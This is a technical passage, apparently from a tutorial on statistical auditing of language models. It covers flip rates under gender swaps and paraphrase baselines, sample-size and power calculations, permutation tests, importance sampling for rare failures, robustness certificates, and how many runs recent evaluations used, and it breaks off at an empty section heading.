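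Some flips may come from neither the factor nor general sensitivity, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. If the assistant says yes to a vignette 95% of the time, whatever the wording, and the auditor runs each version once, the two answers differ with probability 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.5%. Taking the majority of three runs for each version lowers this to 1.4%. Young and Matthews measured this noise for one of their five models and left the other four to future work.

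Their main counterfactual also changes both the gender and the first name. To separate the two effects, they added a version that changes only the gender and one that changes only the name, for example from Keisha to Aaliyah, both from their list of names for Black women. If the name-only version flips as many answers as the main one, the auditor has little reason to attribute the flips to gender.

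To measure sensitivity to gender, she therefore needs to subtract the flip rate under a benign edit from the flip rate under the gender swap. A benign edit is one of similar size that should not affect the answer.

### Gender swaps against paraphrases

Yang and colleagues made this comparison on 919 vignettes from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions. They removed questions where gender matters clinically and swapped every gendered term in the rest. As a baseline, they had GPT-5.2 paraphrase one randomly chosen sentence in each vignette. The paraphrase changed about the same share of tokens (words and word fragments) as the swap did.

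| Model | Flips, gender swap | Flips, paraphrase | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 8B | 14.9% | 14.1% | 0.272 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 70B | 7.4% | 6.0% | 0.038 |

The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large in favour of the gender swap if the two edits had the same flip rate. For the smaller model, the swap caused hardly more flips than the paraphrase, and chance easily explains the gap. For the larger model, the gap is harder to attribute to chance, but it is only 1.4 points, a fifth of the raw flip rate.

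In causal inference terms, a gender swap is a compound treatment. It changes both the patient's gender and the wording at particular points in the input, so the flip rate measures their combined effect.

### Telling two flip rates apart

The gap of 0.8 points might still be real. To find out how many vignettes could settle the question, suppose first that the auditor applies the gender swap to one random sample of n vignettes and the paraphrase to another. The variance of the difference between the two observed rates is the sum of their variances,

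[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n.

In a two-sided test at the 5% level, the observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard deviations. To get such a result 80% of the time (80% power), the true difference must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard deviations. Solving for n gives

n ≈ 2.80² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

With p₁ = 14.9% and p₂ = 14.1%, the auditor needs about 30,400 vignettes in each condition. Estimating the first rate alone with a margin of error of 0.8 points would take only about 7,600. The comparison requires four times as many per condition because the difference between two rates has twice the variance of one rate, and 80% power roughly doubles the sample size again.

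### Using the same vignettes for both edits

She can use far fewer vignettes by applying both edits to each one. Only the vignettes that flip under one edit but not the other, called discordant pairs, help to tell the edits apart. Close calls that flip under almost any edit don't help, and neither do vignettes that never flip.

Let b be the share of vignettes that flip only under the gender swap and c the share that flip only under the paraphrase. The difference between the flip rates is d = b − c, because vignettes that flip under both edits cancel out. If the auditor scores each vignette as 1, −1 or 0 accordingly, the scores have mean d and variance b + c − d². The number of vignettes is then

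n ≈ 2.80² × (b + c − d²) / d².

For a gap of 0.8 points, the requirement depends almost entirely on the discordant share, b + c:

| Discordant share | Vignettes needed |
|---|---|
| 0.8% (every discordant pair flips under the gender swap) | about 1,000 |
| 5% | 6,100 |
| 12% | 14,700 |
| 15% | 18,400 |
| 24.8% (flips under the two edits are unrelated) | 30,400 |

Yang and colleagues used a paired test. They repeatedly drew 919 vignettes with replacement, kept both edits of each vignette together, and counted how often the gender swap's flip rate was no higher than the paraphrase's. The p-value of 0.272 for the smaller model implies a discordant share of roughly 12–15%. Pairing would therefore reduce the requirement to 14,700–18,400 vignettes. Each vignette needs three queries (the base input and two edits), for a total of about 44,000 to 55,000 queries. The unpaired design needs nearly 122,000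 queries because it uses two sets of 30,400 vignettes with two queries each.

An auditor can also apply McNemar's test to the discordant pairs, treating each one as a coin toss. The smaller model's results would be consistent with, for example, 61 vignettes that flipped only under the gender swap and 54 that flipped only under the paraphrase. A fair coin gives 61 or more heads in 115 tosses about 29% of the time, so these counts are no evidence of a gender effect.

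The result is not evidence against a gender-specific effect either. With 919 vignettes and this discordant share, a one-sided test has 80% power only if the gap is at least about three points. If the true gap were 0.8 points, the test would detect it about one time in six. The data are compatible with a gender swap causing three points more flips than a paraphrase, or 1.5 points fewer. If the swap actually causes flips at the same rate as a paraphrase, the auditor would need between 7,400 and 9,300 vignettes for 80% power to show that it adds less than one point.

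### The MedPerturb results with a baseline

Yang and colleagues also revisited MedPerturb, whose original analysis found that gender and style changes affected language models more than they affected clinicians. They used 100 vignettes, the same four rewrites (gender swapped, gender removed, uncertain language, colourful language) and the same three triage questions. They tested two Llama 3.1 models with five measures of change, for a total of 120 tests, and divided the 5% error probability by 12 within each group of 12 tests.

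Only five tests showed a significant difference from the matched paraphrase, all for colourful language on the smaller model. The largest was 17 points more flips on the question of whether the patient could manage at home. No test of a gender edit was significant.

With 100 vignettes and this correction, however, the tests could detect only large effects on the flip rate. If 20% of the pairs were discordant, the tests would reach 80% power only if the gender edit's flip rate were about 15 percentage points higher than the paraphrase's. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their medical datasets are small, and they interpret these results as a failure to distinguish the edits, not as proof that gender has no effect.

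They also checked whether controlling for random decoding alone was enough. They drew ten answers to each prompt and compared the differences between original and rewritten prompts with those expected from repeated runs. In 14 of the 24 combinations of rewrite, question and model, the differences exceeded this noise, including two with a gender swap on the larger model. Twelve of those 14 did not exceed the paraphrase baseline on any of the five measures. The two checks use different statistics, and the paraphrase test is more demanding, so the change of baseline may not explain the whole drop in the number of effects detected.

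### Effects that flips miss

Two of the five measures, the relative entropy introduced earlier and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compare the probabilities that the model gives to the possible answers. The Jensen–Shannon divergence averages the relative entropies of the two distributions from their midpoint and ranges from 0 to 1. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the divergence is 0.02, while a flip count misses the change because the answer is still "yes".

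Yang and colleagues compared the measures in simulations that added random shifts of a known size to the models' real outputs on the triage questions, with 1,000 repetitions per setting. For one question, the probability measures detected moderate effects almost every time, while flip counts rarely detected them more often than the 5% expected by chance. The difference was greatest when the model gave nearly every patient the same answer. Part of the advantage comes from the simulation's design, which drew each yes or no at random from the probabilities, so only the flip counts contained decoding noise. On the real MedQA data, the probability measure gave p-values of 0.285 and 0.016, compared with 0.272 and 0.038 for flips.

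The method did find gender bias in a larger dataset. Yang and colleagues gave two Qwen3 models 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses and asked for each person's profession. Changing a biography from male to female multiplied the odds of "professor" by about 0.6 in both models. If a model had given the two professions equal probability, this would lower the probability of "professor" from 50% to 38%. But the models usually gave one profession a much higher probability than the other, so the swap changed few answers. In the larger model, the gender swap changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did.

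This gap is slightly smaller than the one on MedQA, but it was significant at p < 0.001 with about five times as many texts because the discordant share was low. The p-value implies that this share was at most about 3%. On a separate set of 1,724 biographies, the flip count no longer detected the effect in the smaller model (p = 0.093), but the divergence still did (p = 0.00002).

The effect on the odds was easy to detect because it always went in the same direction. Comparing only the size of the changes can miss such an effect. In DiscrimEval, a set of 70 decisions about people, describing the person as Black instead of white raised the larger Llama model's log-odds of answering yes by 1.00 on average, which multiplies the odds by 2.7. Yang and colleagues found no significant difference between the size of the changes from this edit and from a paraphrase. But paraphrases may raise the log-odds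 in some cases and lower them in others, so that their effects cancel out over many people, while an average shift of 1.00 remains. An auditor who suspects bias for or against a group should therefore test the direction of the changes as well as their size.

The probability measures also require the model's next-token probabilities, which some companies don't provide and which mean little when the answer is a paragraph of advice.

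### Comparing free-text answers

Counting flips by exact comparison does not work for open-ended answers. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment with five tiny edits to each of 20 prompts, such as a changed punctuation mark. Only 5% of the outputs stayed the same.

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, compare the meanings of many answers. The auditor collects k answers to the original prompt and k to the changed one. A second model converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The auditor then computes two sets of similarities, one between pairs of answers to the original prompt and one between pairs with an answer from each prompt. If the change had no effect, the two sets should have similar distributions. The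 statistic ω, here a Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the distributions differ.

To find out whether ω is larger than chance would produce, she pools the 2k answers, randomly relabels half of them as "original" and computes ω again. She repeats this B times. The p-value is

(1 + number of relabelled values at least as large as the real one) / (1 + B).

If the two prompts produce answers from the same distribution, every relabelling is equally likely, so the test is valid whatever that distribution looks like. The test must shuffle the answers rather than the similarities between them, because similarities that share an answer are correlated. Shuffling needs no further queries to the model.

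Rauba and colleagues treat k, the number of answers per prompt, as a setting to adapt to each problem and don't state the value they used. Very small values can't work because three answers per prompt allow only 20 ways to choose which of the six are "original", so the p-value can hardly fall below 5%. The number needed for adequate power grows with 1/ω², where ω is the effect size, so detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many answers. By their formula, testing ten changes instead of one, with the error probability divided by ten, takes about 70% more answers per prompt. For yes-or-no answers, the auditor can use the two-rate formula, by which distinguishing a 95% chance of yes from an 85% chance takes about 140 runs of each prompt, and distinguishing 95% from 93% takes about 2,200.

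A small p-value means that the difference between the two sets of answers would be surprising if the prompts had the same effect. It doesn't measure the size of the change, because with enough answers even a trivial shift becomes significant. A large p-value may only mean that k was too small.

The statistic ω is meant to measure the size of the effect, but it is hard to interpret on its own because it is above zero even for two finite samples from the same distribution. Rauba and colleagues asked GPT-4 a medical question after telling it to act in various roles. For four medical roles, ω was between 0.20 and 0.25 and not significant. It was 0.32 and significant for a comedian, but 0.27 and not significant for a child.

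Whether an effect is significant also depends on the distance measure and the embedding model. In one comparison, two of eight roles had a significant effect when measured with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, but all eight did with a different distance measure. None of the four medical roles had a significant effect on GPT-3.5 with the default embedding model, but all four did with three other embedding models, although ω was only 0.02 to 0.09.

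The permutation test accounts for random decoding but not for general sensitivity to wording. *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (2024), an earlier version of the work, applied the test to paraphrases that kept the meaning. If paraphrasing had no effect, about 5% of the tests would be significant. The averages were 5% for GPT-3.5, 15% for GPT-4 and 33% for Gemma-2-9B, although they varied widely between runs. For a model like Gemma, a significant result after a gender swap is therefore weak evidence that the change in gender itself affected the output.

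Rauba and colleagues also compared edits to a patient's record that should change the recommendation, such as a new diabetes diagnosis, with edits that shouldn't, such as a new name. An auditor could use the second kind as a baseline. For the three models on the group's conference poster, the p-values separated the two kinds of edit with scores of 0.65, 0.56 and 0.43, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A low score can mean that the model ignores important details, that it overreacts to unimportant ones, or that the test had too few answers to detect the difference.

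### Whether the baseline decides the result

One objection is that the auditor's choice of baseline determines the conclusion. Yang and colleagues provide evidence for this by repeating the MedPerturb analysis with a second baseline, which adds the sentence "A family member came with me to the appointment." The table shows how much higher each rewrite's flip rate was than each baseline's, in percentage points, on the question about managing at home.

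| Rewrite | Model | Compared with matched paraphrase | Compared with added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender swap | 8B | 0 | 2 |
| Gender swap | 70B | 0 | 1 |
| Uncertain language | 8B | 0 | 12 |
| Uncertain language | 70B | 0 | 8 |
| Colourful language | 8B | 17 | 26 |
| Colourful language | 70B | 2 | 10 |

Whether uncertain language appears to have an effect depends on the baseline, while the gender swap shows little effect against either one. Most of the disagreement between the baselines probably comes from the size of their edits. When Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 change 5% of a vignette's tokens, the smaller model's answer to this question flipped on 6% of vignettes, compared with 14% when GPT-5.2 changed 60% of the tokens. Adding uncertainty typically changes more than half of the tokens, so a baseline that adds a single sentence changes too little text for a fair comparison.

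Matching a paraphrase to the size of an edit is easy when the edit is small but difficult when it is large. For the gender edits, 98% of the paraphrases came within half a percentage point of the intended share of changed tokens. For edits that changed more than 20% of the tokens, only 22% of the paraphrases came that close, and the rest changed too little. The significant effects found for colourful language may therefore be slightly overestimated.

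Paraphrases can also make the baseline too high if they accidentally change the clinical picture. A real gender effect then has to be larger to stand out. The auditor should have a clinician check a sample of the paraphrases before using them as a baseline.

A low p-value against one baseline accounts for the random choice of vignettes but not for the choice of baseline. *Testing for LLM response differences* (2025) addresses this by basing the null hypothesis on a set of irrelevant rewordings. An auditor can do something similar by writing 19 rules for benign edits the same size as the gender swap and measuring the flip rate under each. If the gender swap were another edit of this kind, it would have a 1 in 20 chance of producing the highest of the 20 flip rates. With fewer than 19 rules, this comparison can't reach the 5% level, however many vignettes she uses.

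Some claims can be tested without a baseline. If a hospital requires that men and women with the same symptoms get the same answer, a 14.9% flip rate violates the requirement even if paraphrases cause just as many flips. The baseline matters when the hospital asks the developer to fix the problem, because training the assistant to ignore gender would do little if its answers flip just as often when someone rewords a sentence.

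## Rare failures and worst cases

A flip rate far below 1% can matter. If a health service handles a million messages a year, a flip rate of 1 in 100,000 changes the answer for about ten patients. The detection formula requires 299,572 draws without a flip to rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence. Few auditors can run that many draws, especially if a clinician has to check the rewordings.

Estimating such a rate takes even more draws. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate that it takes about ten million draws to measure a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate. For small p, the standard error √(p(1 − p)/n) equals p/10 when n is about 100/p, so the auditor needs to see about 100 failures, however small p is.

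### Average-case and worst-case claims

The flip rate averages over the perturbation distribution, whereas a worst-case claim requires that no allowed counterfactual changes the answer. *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) defines both kinds of measure for inputs within a given distance of the original. It uses "local robustness" for the worst-case property, that all of these inputs keep the original label, and "probabilistic local robustness" for the share that do.

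Suppose one wording in a million flips the triage assistant's answer. An audit with 100 draws has a probability of 1 − 0.999999^100, or about 1 in 10,000, of finding such a wording. It will almost certainly find no flips and report an upper limit of 3%. That limit is correct for the flip rate, but it doesn't rule out that some wording flips the answer. A 95% chance of finding a flip takes about three million draws. If there are exactly a million wordings and only one flips the answer, the auditor has to test 950,000 of them without repeats for the same chance.

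The claim a hospital needs depends on who chooses the wording. The flip rate is informative about patients who write once, but a low rate offers little protection against someone who keeps rewriting a message until the assistant grants an appointment. A program that tries a million random wordings has a 63% chance of finding one that works.

Formal verification can prove a worst-case claim by analysing the network's weights instead of sampling its answers. But verification is NP-complete, and Levy and colleagues note that the time required can grow exponentially with network size. This rules the method out for large language models. Many auditors also have no access to the weights.

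### Importance sampling

An auditor who knows roughly which counterfactuals cause failures can use importance sampling to estimate a small flip rate with fewer draws. She draws those counterfactuals more often than they occur under the perturbation distribution, then gives each one a smaller weight to compensate.

Let P(z) be the probability of counterfactual z under the perturbation distribution, and let Q(z) be the probability with which she actually draws it. Each flip counts as P(z)/Q(z) instead of 1, and each unchanged answer still counts as 0. The estimate is the average of these values. A flip that she draws ten times too often counts a tenth as much, so the two changes cancel and the estimate is right on average:

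Σ Q(z) × flip(z) × P(z)/Q(z) = Σ P(z) × flip(z) = p.

This requires Q(z) to be above zero wherever a flip is possible.

Suppose 1% of rewordings misspell a drug name. The assistant flips on 10% of these and on 0.01% of the others, for an overall flip rate of 0.11%. The table shows how many draws the auditor needs to estimate that rate with a standard error one tenth its size, depending on how often she draws a misspelling.

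| Share of draws with a misspelling | Weight of a flip with a misspelling | Weight of any other flip | Draws needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (plain sampling) | 1 | 1 | 90,900 |
| 24% | 0.042 | 1.3 | 14,000 |
| 50% | 0.02 | 1.98 | 17,800 |
| 90% | 0.011 | 9.9 | 82,000 |
| 99.9% | 0.010 | 990 | 8,100,000 |

The best share of draws with misspellings is about 24%, which reduces the number of draws needed by a factor of 6.5. If the auditor draws misspellings almost all the time, she needs about 90 times as many draws as with plain sampling, because each flip without a misspelling then counts 990 times. In most such audits, she wouldn't notice the problem. Only about ten of 10,000 draws would have no misspelling, and the chance that at least one of those ten would flip is 0.1%. The observed variance would usually be small, so she would trust an estimate that missed part of the flip rate.

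She can prevent extreme weights by drawing a fixed fraction λ of her samples from the original distribution, which is called defensive sampling. Q(z) is then at least λP(z) everywhere, so no weight exceeds 1/λ. With λ = 0.1, no flip counts as more than ten, and even a badly chosen Q raises the variance to at most about ten times that of plain sampling. Bounded weights also give the outcomes a known range, which Hoeffding's inequality and the empirical Bernstein inequality require.

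### Learning where a model fails

Kim and colleagues used importance sampling to measure how often three small language models fail on easy math questions. They wrote nine templates based on questions from GSM8K and generated about 100,000 versions of each by changing names and numbers. Each model answered each version several times, and it failed if its majority answer was wrong or the vote was tied.

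The failures clustered around particular values. When gpt-oss-20b was run with low reasoning effort on a question about juggling balls, 82% of its failures involved the fraction 2/7. On a question about a fruit harvest, 81% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's failures involved a field of 35 units.

Kim and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to find such values without testing every version. It starts by drawing each placeholder's values with equal probability. After each round, it computes how often each value occurs among the failures, using weights that correct for uneven sampling, and moves the probabilities a tenth of the way towards those frequencies. After ten rounds, it adds a share of draws from the original distribution to keep the weights bounded. It adjusts each placeholder separately, so it can't directly target a pair of values that causes failures only in combination.

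The method reduced the number of questions most for Gemini on the fruit question with a majority vote over 16 answers. In that case, uniform sampling would have needed 156 times as many questions for a confidence interval of the same width. With λ = 0.1, the median reduction over 52 combinations of model, template and number of votes was only a factor of 2.8, and in a few cases the method gave no reduction.

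Majority voting explains much of the variation. For Gemini on the fruit question, the saving was a factor of 1.06 with four answers per vote, 2.75 with eight and 156 with 16. Voting removes occasional random errors and leaves the questions that the model consistently gets wrong, which are easier to target. A patient who gets a single answer from the triage assistant is exposed to both kinds of error. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method may work less well without voting.

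The reported savings are also somewhat optimistic for an auditor planning a new study. Kim and colleagues considered only combinations of sample sizes, for learning Q and for the final estimate, whose intervals contained the true rate about as often as intended, and they reported savings from the best of these. They could check how often the intervals contained the true rate because they had already collected answers to every question.

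None of the estimated failure rates came close to five nines, or 99.999% reliability, despite the paper's title. The lowest was 0.017%, or 99.983% reliability. Nine of the 27 pairs of model and template had no failures among roughly 100,000 questions with eight answers per vote, and Kim and colleagues excluded them from the comparison of savings. For pairs without failures, they report an upper limit of 0.00053% on the failure rate, but this is based on a million resamples of stored answers, which provide less information than a million new questions would.

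The exclusions reflect a limit of the method, which can't improve its sampling until a draw produces a failure. At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, a round of 10,000 uniform draws has about a 10% chance of containing one. The method therefore reduces the number of samples needed to measure a rare failure after the auditor has found some examples, but not the number needed to find the first.

The measurements distinguished models that looked equally good on an ordinary benchmark. On a question about the length of fish, with 16 answers per vote, all three models were more than 99.9% accurate, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed 0.061% of the time, compared with 0.025% for gpt-oss-20b.

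To use the method on the triage assistant, the auditor must calculate the weight P(z)/Q(z). This is easy if a template fills in ages, drugs and symptoms from lists, but hard if a language model writes the rewordings. In that case she can choose the model's instructions at random, such as whether to misspell a drug's name or write in an anxious tone, and change only the probabilities of those instructions between P and Q. For a given instruction, the model produces each rewording with the same probability under P and Q, so that probability cancels out of the weight.

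### Skipping regions that cannot fail

The auditor can also save draws if she can prove that some counterfactuals never flip the answer. Suppose these make up a share s of the perturbation distribution. She samples only from the rest and multiplies the observed flip rate by 1 − s. The variance of the estimate falls from p(1 − p)/n to

p(1 − s − p)/n.

If an auditor can prove that a fraction s of the input distribution is stable, she can sample only from the rest. For a small flip rate, this reduces the number of draws by a factor of about 1/(1 − s). With 90% of the distribution proven stable, ruling out an overall flip rate of 1 in 100,000 takes about 30,000 draws instead of 300,000.

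Eamaz and Soltanalian (2026) tested this form of stratified sampling in *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models*. They replaced or deleted a single weight in the final layer of GPT-2, rather than changing the input, and measured how often this changed the predicted next word or caused a new error on 23,735 texts. For many weights, they could prove that no prediction would change, because the gap between the top word's score and every other word's was larger than any shift the edit could cause.

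The provably harmless cases made up between 82% and 96.5% of the distribution, depending on the type of edit and outcome. Skipping them reduced the number of queries needed for a given expected squared error by 82% to 97%. The gain was smaller for upper confidence limits in large audits. With 256 queries, the 95% limit from plain sampling was typically 2.2 to 4.6 times as high as the stratified one, but with 16,384 queries it was only 12% to 25% higher. These figures leave out the work of proving which edits are harmless, and Eamaz and Soltanalian did not measure whether the method saves time overall.

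Such proofs are harder to obtain for reworded inputs, but the software around the model can sometimes provide one. If the hospital's system converts every message to lower case before the assistant reads it, and the model always gives the same answer to the same text, then changes in capitalisation can't affect the answer. An earlier test that found no flips in a group of rewordings doesn't prove that the group contains none.

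### Extrapolating from the model's scores

Two other methods estimate small flip rates from a few thousand draws or fewer by using the model's probabilities. Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues (2021), in *CC-Cert*, start from half the gap between the two most likely classes, d. If no class probability moves by d or more, the classifier's answer can't change. Let Z be the largest movement caused by a random change to the image. The same exponential step as in the proof of Hoeffding's inequality then gives

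P(flip) ≤ P(Z ≥ d) ≤ E[e^(tZ)] / e^(td)

for every positive t.

The average E[e^(tZ)] is unknown, so CC-Cert estimates it from 200 altered images and picks the t that gives the smallest bound. It repeats this 30 times, takes the largest bound and divides it by 0.9 as a safety margin. With these 6,000 altered images, Pautov and colleagues certify failure rates below 1 in 10 billion. If none of the 6,000 images caused a failure, an exact binomial upper limit on the failure rate would be about 1 in 2,000.

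The difference depends on the assumption that the standard deviation of e^(tZ) is about as large as its mean. Suppose the triage assistant gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, so d is 0.4. Most rewordings move this probability by 0.1, but 1 in 100,000 moves it by 0.9 and flips the answer. An audit with 6,000 draws misses all such rewordings 94% of the time. When it misses them, CC-Cert with t = 50 would give an upper bound of about 1 in 3 million, although the true flip rate is 30 times higher. A larger t would make the bound even smaller.

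In this example, the standard deviation of e^(tZ) is about 316 times its mean. If the two were equal, the theorem would limit the chance of underestimating the bound to about 5 in 10^15. Here the limit is 99.9%, which is practically no guarantee. The auditor can't detect the violation from her sample, because all the movements she has seen are the same size. The proof also assumes t is fixed, but the algorithm chooses it from the data.

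Pautov and colleagues compared their certificates with a test that ran each image through a grid of settings, with 20 values for each type of change. In most cases, the share of certified images was slightly below the share that passed the whole grid, as it should be for a cautious method. In two of 36 comparisons it was slightly above, even for certificates that limit the failure rate to 1 in 10 billion. If both tests used the same images, at least one certified image failed somewhere on the grid. The certificate allows failures that rare, but they would be unlikely to appear on such a coarse grid.

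RoMA, the method that Levy and colleagues adapted to language models, instead fits a normal distribution to the probability of the runner-up class. Before fitting, it tests whether the probabilities look normal and, if they don't, applies a transformation that may make them so. The fitted curve then gives the chance that the runner-up's probability becomes large enough to change the answer.

To check RoMA, Levy and colleagues used Exact Count, an algorithm that divides the whole input space of a small network into safe and unsafe regions. On the six networks for which Exact Count finished within 24 hours, the two methods' results differed by at most one percentage point. But these networks failed on between 10.6% and 95.4% of inputs, so the comparison doesn't show that the fitted curve is accurate for rare failures. Counting failures among 2,500 random inputs would have estimated these networks'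 failure rates with a standard error of at most one percentage point.

A normality test mainly checks the bulk of the data, so it can miss problems in the far tail, where rare failures occur. If the runner-up's probability averages 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.05, its chance of exceeding 0.5 under the fitted normal curve is about 1 in a billion. But if 1 rewording in 10,000 contains a garbled drug name that raises this probability to 0.9, a sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing no such rewording, and its values may still look normal.

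Levy and colleagues tested two versions of BERT, a small language model. When they replaced words with similar ones, the normality assumption held for 82% and 75% of sentences. It failed for typing errors, even after the transformation. For these errors, they could test every possible single-letter replacement, and the models kept the right answer 94.6% and 93.8% of the time, close to the 94.4% and 93.9% estimated from a sample. The estimated averages were therefore accurate even without normality, but with failure rates of about 6%, these tests again provide little evidence about the tail.

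### From single inputs to a whole population

CC-Cert and RoMA concern variants of one input at a time, while *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, 2025) makes a claim about the whole population of inputs. It requires a robustness oracle, a procedure that returns the distance from an input to the nearest one with a different answer. The certificate limits the probability that this distance is below ρ for a random input on which the model's confidence is at least κ. Much like the any-variant rate, it combines a worst-case test around each input with an average over inputs.

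The auditor draws inputs at random and records the confidence and the distance for each. If no sufficiently confident input has a distance below ρ, confident but fragile inputs are probably rare. For one pair of ρ and κ fixed in advance, the binomial formula applies, and 368 inputs with no such case rule out a share of 1% or more with an error probability of 2.5%.

Blohm and colleagues want the certificate to hold for all pairs of ρ and κ at once, so that the auditor can choose a pair after seeing the results. The sample must then be an ε-net, which contains at least one input from every region of the relevant kind whose probability is at least ε. Each region depends only on ρ and κ, so the required sample size doesn't depend on the length of the input, the number of classes or the model. With ε at 1% and the same error probability, their formula gives about 6,500 inputs.

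The 1% is a share of all inputs. To get the limit for inputs that are confident enough, the auditor has to divide the 1% by the probability that an input is confident enough. If only 10% of inputs are, the certificate limits the fragile share of those inputs to 10%. Ruling out rare failures also takes many inputs. With ε at 1 in 100,000, the formula requires nearly 11 million, each with its own call to the oracle.

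The certificate also depends on the oracle. If the only allowed change to a vignette is swapping in one of 500 names, the auditor can test every name and get an exact result for that vignette. For large networks that formal verification can't handle, Blohm and colleagues suggest adversarial attacks, which search for a nearby input with a different answer. An attack may miss the nearest such input, so the distance it returns can be too large. The certificate then describes robustness only against that attack, and a stronger attack could find failures much closer to the original inputs.

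### What adversarial search adds

Adversarial search can find failures that random sampling would almost never reach, and one confirmed flip is enough to refute a worst-case claim.

But the number of flips a search finds isn't an estimate of the flip rate. If a search program tries 10,000 wordings, choosing each one based on earlier responses, and finds three flips, the true rate could be far above or below 3 in 10,000. The program may have made most of its attempts in a small region where flips are common, or missed such a region. It may also have found a wording that the perturbation distribution never produces, in which case the flip adds nothing to p.

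The auditor can still use the results to estimate a rate. If the three flips all involve misspelled drug names, she can draw misspellings more often in a new sample and apply importance weights. She can't include the original three flips in that estimate unless she knows how likely the search was to try each wording, since the weights require that probability.

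## How common sample sizes compare with the bounds

Recent evaluations of language models have used from 3 to 100 samples per item. Before comparing these numbers with the bounds, an auditor has to know whether each sample is a new counterfactual of one input, a new base input, or another run of an unchanged prompt. Twenty runs of the same chest-pain vignette would show how much the triage assistant's answer varies at random, but not how rewording the vignette affects it.

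### How evaluators chose their numbers

Zhang and colleagues use three perturbed inputs per factor by default. To check this, they tried one to ten per factor on 30 questions about social bias with two models, using the estimates from ten as the reference. Most of the improvement came from adding a second input, and estimates from five were already very close to the reference. The number of queries also mattered, since three inputs per factor already took about 14,000 queries per model.

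For some factors, three counterfactuals make up the whole list of replacements. When Zhang and colleagues test a number in a mathematics problem, they replace it with half, double or triple the original value. Running all three gives the exact flip rate for that list. Three independent draws would cover the list only 22% of the time, so an auditor with a list this short should run every item.

*Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Parziale, Catolino and colleagues, 2025) uses twelve pairs of prompts per topic. A topic links a stereotype to two groups, such as emotional sensitivity in gay and straight men. The prompts in a pair differ only in the group they mention, and each pair is worded differently. In a robustness audit, these would be twelve base inputs with one counterfactual each.

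Parziale and colleagues based the number twelve on the vocabulary of the prompts. They had a language model write one pair at a time and tracked the entropy per token, a measure of how varied the words are. They stopped when three pairs in a row each added less than 0.02 bits, with a limit of 20 pairs. The median topic met the entropy threshold after eleven or twelve pairs, depending on the type of bias. They assume that more varied wording exposes more bias, but a prompt that adds few new words can still be the first to produce a flip.

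Other evaluators count repeated runs of the same prompt. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four models, 20 times each, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or full help. For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen checked how often the most common label in a smaller sample matched the most common label over all 20 runs. With three runs, the labels matched 95.1% of the time, so Larsen recommends at least three runs per prompt. For agreement above 97%, Larsen advises one run at temperature zero, three at a low temperature, more at higher ones, and ten if the evaluator pools several temperatures.

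Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, ran 90 safety prompts 100 times each at temperature 0, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. Broadwater used fewer runs at higher temperatures because failures were expected to be more common there. The estimates seemed to settle after about 20 to 50 runs per prompt, so Broadwater concludes that further runs add little. But for one model, GPT-OSS 20B, the failure rate fell from about 8% at temperature 0 to 3% at 0.8, so it had the fewest runs where its failures were rarest. At a 3% failure rate, 20 runs of a prompt produce no failures more than half the time.

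In *One Run Is Not Enough*, Ni, Evkaya and de Carvalho (2026) ran 41 data science questions 100 times each under identical settings. They present this as a Monte Carlo study, which estimates a distribution by repeating a random process many times.

### What each size can support

The table applies the earlier formulas to these sample sizes, assuming independent yes-or-no outcomes and 95% confidence. The rate is the flip rate for perturbed inputs and the failure rate of a single prompt for repeated runs.

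| Samples | Lowest rate with a 95% chance of appearing at least once | Chance of missing a 5% rate | Hoeffding margin, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 86% | ±78 |
| 5 | 45% | 77% | ±61 |
| 12 | 22% | 54% | ±39 |
| 20 | 14% | 36% | ±30 |
| 50 | 6% | 8% | ±19 |
| 100 | 3% | 0.6% | ±14 |

Three counterfactuals without a flip are too few even to show that the triage assistant usually keeps its answer. Of the sample sizes in the table, only 100 exceeds the 59 draws needed to rule out a flip rate of 5%.

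Exact intervals are narrower, but the small samples remain uninformative. If one of three counterfactuals flips, the Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 1% to 91%. It runs from 27% to 73% if ten of 20 flip, and from 40% to 60% if 50 of 100 flip.

An interval of that width is narrow enough to support the main finding of Ni and colleagues. On hard questions about supervised learning, GPT-4o's scores had nearly the largest possible standard deviation, which means that about half the runs got full marks and the other half failed. A hundred runs are enough to show that a single answer to such a question is about as likely to fail as to get full marks, but not enough to show whether a model with a 97% success rate is better or worse than last year's model with 95%.

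In the study by Parziale and colleagues, how the answers are compared matters much more than how many pairs are tested. A pair fails if the similarity between its two answers is below 0.9. GPT-4o mini failed 75% of the pairs under one similarity measure and at most 6.3% under another. If the pairs are independent, three give a 98% chance of seeing a failure at the 75% rate, while it takes 46 to give a 95% chance at the 6.3% rate. Parziale and colleagues adopted the measure that produced the most failures, but a low similarity score can also reflect ordinary variation between two acceptable answers.

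### How ReliableEval arrives at a small number

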